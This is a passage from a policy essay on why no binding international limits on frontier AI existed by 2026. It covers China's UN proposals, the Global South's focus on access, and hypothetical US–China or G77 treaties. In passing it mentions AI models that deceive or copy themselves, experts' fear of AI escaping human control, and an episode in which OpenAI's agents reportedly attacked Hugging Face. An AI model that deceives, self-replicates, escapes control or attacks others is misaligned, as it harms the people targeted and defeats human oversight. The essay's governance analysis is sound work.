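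China's more specific proposals are less demanding. In July 2026 it gave a UN meeting on cybersecurity a position paper calling for a worldwide system to test large models and grade their cybersecurity risks. Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026) reports that the paper also says every country has the right to choose its own AI path and products. A grading system might one day help inspectors enforce a limit, but grading a model as dangerous does not stop anyone from releasing it.

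Abroad, China has mostly helped other countries build AI capacity, working through a UN group of friendly countries. Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* reports that the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China for nearly 200 representatives. At home, China has binding rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. Under a 2024 Chinese standard, developers should also be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. None of this is a commitment to other countries that China will withhold a frontier model.

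Fu also wanted the global system to rest on consensus, which would let any government, including his own, block a rule. China risks little by supporting international rules while the United States refuses them, because nobody will ask China to sign. Mesazhi reports that both Beijing and Washington had rejected calls to slow AI down. Chinese officials' public statements were vaguer, but China has not offered to accept a limit if the United States accepts the same one.

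Other permanent members of the Security Council were divided. Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua. France's foreign minister urged governments to write common rules at the UN, though President Macron had said the day before that France intended to compete to build frontier models. Britain planned to seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

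### If the whole South had supported a ban

If all 134 members of the G77 had called for a treaty against self-replicating models and Europe had agreed, but the United States and China had refused, companies in those two countries could have carried on as before. All other countries together have only a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI clusters.

A treaty setting binding limits on frontier AI might have ended up like the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The United States has also kept to its position on AI when isolated. Seven months after losing the vote on the Scientific Panel's members, it repeated its objections in the Security Council.

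If developing countries had united behind binding limits, their support might have mattered more for its effect on China. China issues joint statements with the G77 and presents itself as a champion of developing countries, so it would have found a demand from all of them awkward to refuse. If it had accepted, the treaty would have covered 25% of the computing power instead of 10%, and American officials would have found it harder to argue that restraint would let China win the race. This is speculation, but it is the best reason to think that the South's silence weakened support for binding limits.

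Developing countries could also have used access to their markets as leverage. Aguirre wants governments to exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements, and those companies would at least notice if a hundred governments did so together. But enforcing a limit this way would conflict directly with putting access first, because it would cut off the countries' own clinics and firms from the models their governments had been asking for. It would also probably cost the companies little, since most of their revenue comes from richer countries.

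### If Washington and Beijing had agreed

If the United States and China had agreed to the same ban while most of the G77 held back, their agreement would have covered nearly all frontier development. The two governments could have bound each other through a bilateral treaty, without a vote in the General Assembly.

In a similar case, developing countries' reluctance changed the terms of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and left a few holdouts, but did not prevent the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Non-nuclear states then won additions on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament before most of them joined.

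An American-Chinese ban on a frontier capability was a distant but conceivable prospect in 2026. Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries shared some fears, including AI escaping human control. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the two governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September. However, telling a rival about an accident is much easier than giving up a capability, especially for a president who believes his country is ahead.

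Either country would also worry about being the only one to comply. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. It had a good reason, but the episode shows how quickly users move to a less restricted product when another country supplies one.

### What a treaty among a few states would need from the rest

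A treaty limited to the states that host frontier developers would still depend on other countries in several ways, and developing countries could obstruct it more easily in some of these ways than in others.

A binding limit on frontier AI would need control over chips. The main choke points in the chip supply are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States, none of them in the G77, so developing countries could not cut off the supply or keep it open by themselves. But they could make smuggling easier or harder. For example, an inspector tracing missing chips through Singapore or Malaysia would need help from local customs officers.

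A treaty limiting frontier AI would also need authority over data centres. If an American company could train a forbidden model in Abu Dhabi, a ban that applied only on American soil would achieve little. The treaty could apply to the company wherever it operated, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter. This gives the United Arab Emirates, India, Malaysia and Brazil some leverage, and it is one reason Abungu and colleagues think such countries' decisions could matter a great deal.

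Countries without binding limits could become havens for AI development that is prohibited elsewhere. Abungu and colleagues open their 2023 paper with a warning from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". This exaggerates the current problem, because training a frontier model takes more chips and electricity than most countries have, but it may become more accurate. In a hypothetical case where building a model with a prohibited ability takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve the requirement every year, it would take about 3,100 chips after five years, which many more countries could house. Stolen or published weights would spread the ability even faster.

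So a few states could begin limiting frontier AI without most of the South, but they would need more of its cooperation each year. A government that regards the limits as other countries' rule will be slow to inspect a warehouse on its own territory. Balakrishnan made this point when he said that a durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, whether or not it has advanced models or wealth. Pakistan's foreign minister had asked for much the same in the Security Council. Such demands do little to explain why no treaty existed in 2026, but they would strongly affect whether one lasted.

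Britain's plan for the G20 might suit a treaty of this size. The group includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, so some of the important Southern governments would take part from the start. The Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore are not members.

### Whom the analysts blame

Abungu and colleagues give the clearest version of the view that the divide between North and South weakened support for binding limits. They warned in 2023 that countries that have to fight for a voice would be suspicious of other people's proposals. Cai and Guan add a reason why inviting more countries would not be enough. They write that it is easy to get developing countries to sign an agreement and much harder to give them the means to evaluate models or obtain computing power. A government without those means can contribute little to setting a threshold for dangerous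 capabilities.

Together, these arguments imply that the divide kept most governments from advocating limits, so the leading powers never faced a large coalition demanding them. This could have happened without any developing country blocking anything, and it would fit how little developing countries have said about capability limits.

It is less certain that closing the divide would have produced such a coalition. Cai and Guan themselves doubt that the South will act as a unified third force. They expect looser cooperation on subjects such as the cost of computing power, open models and data in local languages, none of which is a limit on AI. A better-equipped South might have asked more effectively for access instead of limits. Even if it had asked for limits, the United States would still have refused.

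Other analysts blame the leading powers. *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, an article in the newsletter Nonzero, says it would have been hard to make effective global AI governance any less likely than it already was, with one of the two AI superpowers led by a president who rejects the idea. Chatham House notes that the UN's dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Their case is hard to answer because a capability limit works only if the countries with frontier developers obey it, and the country with most of them has said repeatedly that it will not accept global governance of AI.

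That refusal is enough to explain why no effective treaty existed after January 2025. It does not explain why governments failed to start on one in 2023 or 2024, when the US government was more open to international safety work, or why other countries did not draft one without the United States, as they had done with nuclear weapons. Developing countries did much of the work on the nuclear treaty, and on frontier AI they put their effort into access instead. Their priorities may therefore help explain why nobody organised a similar campaign among governments. But European governments, which had more money and no need to put access first, did not propose a ban either.
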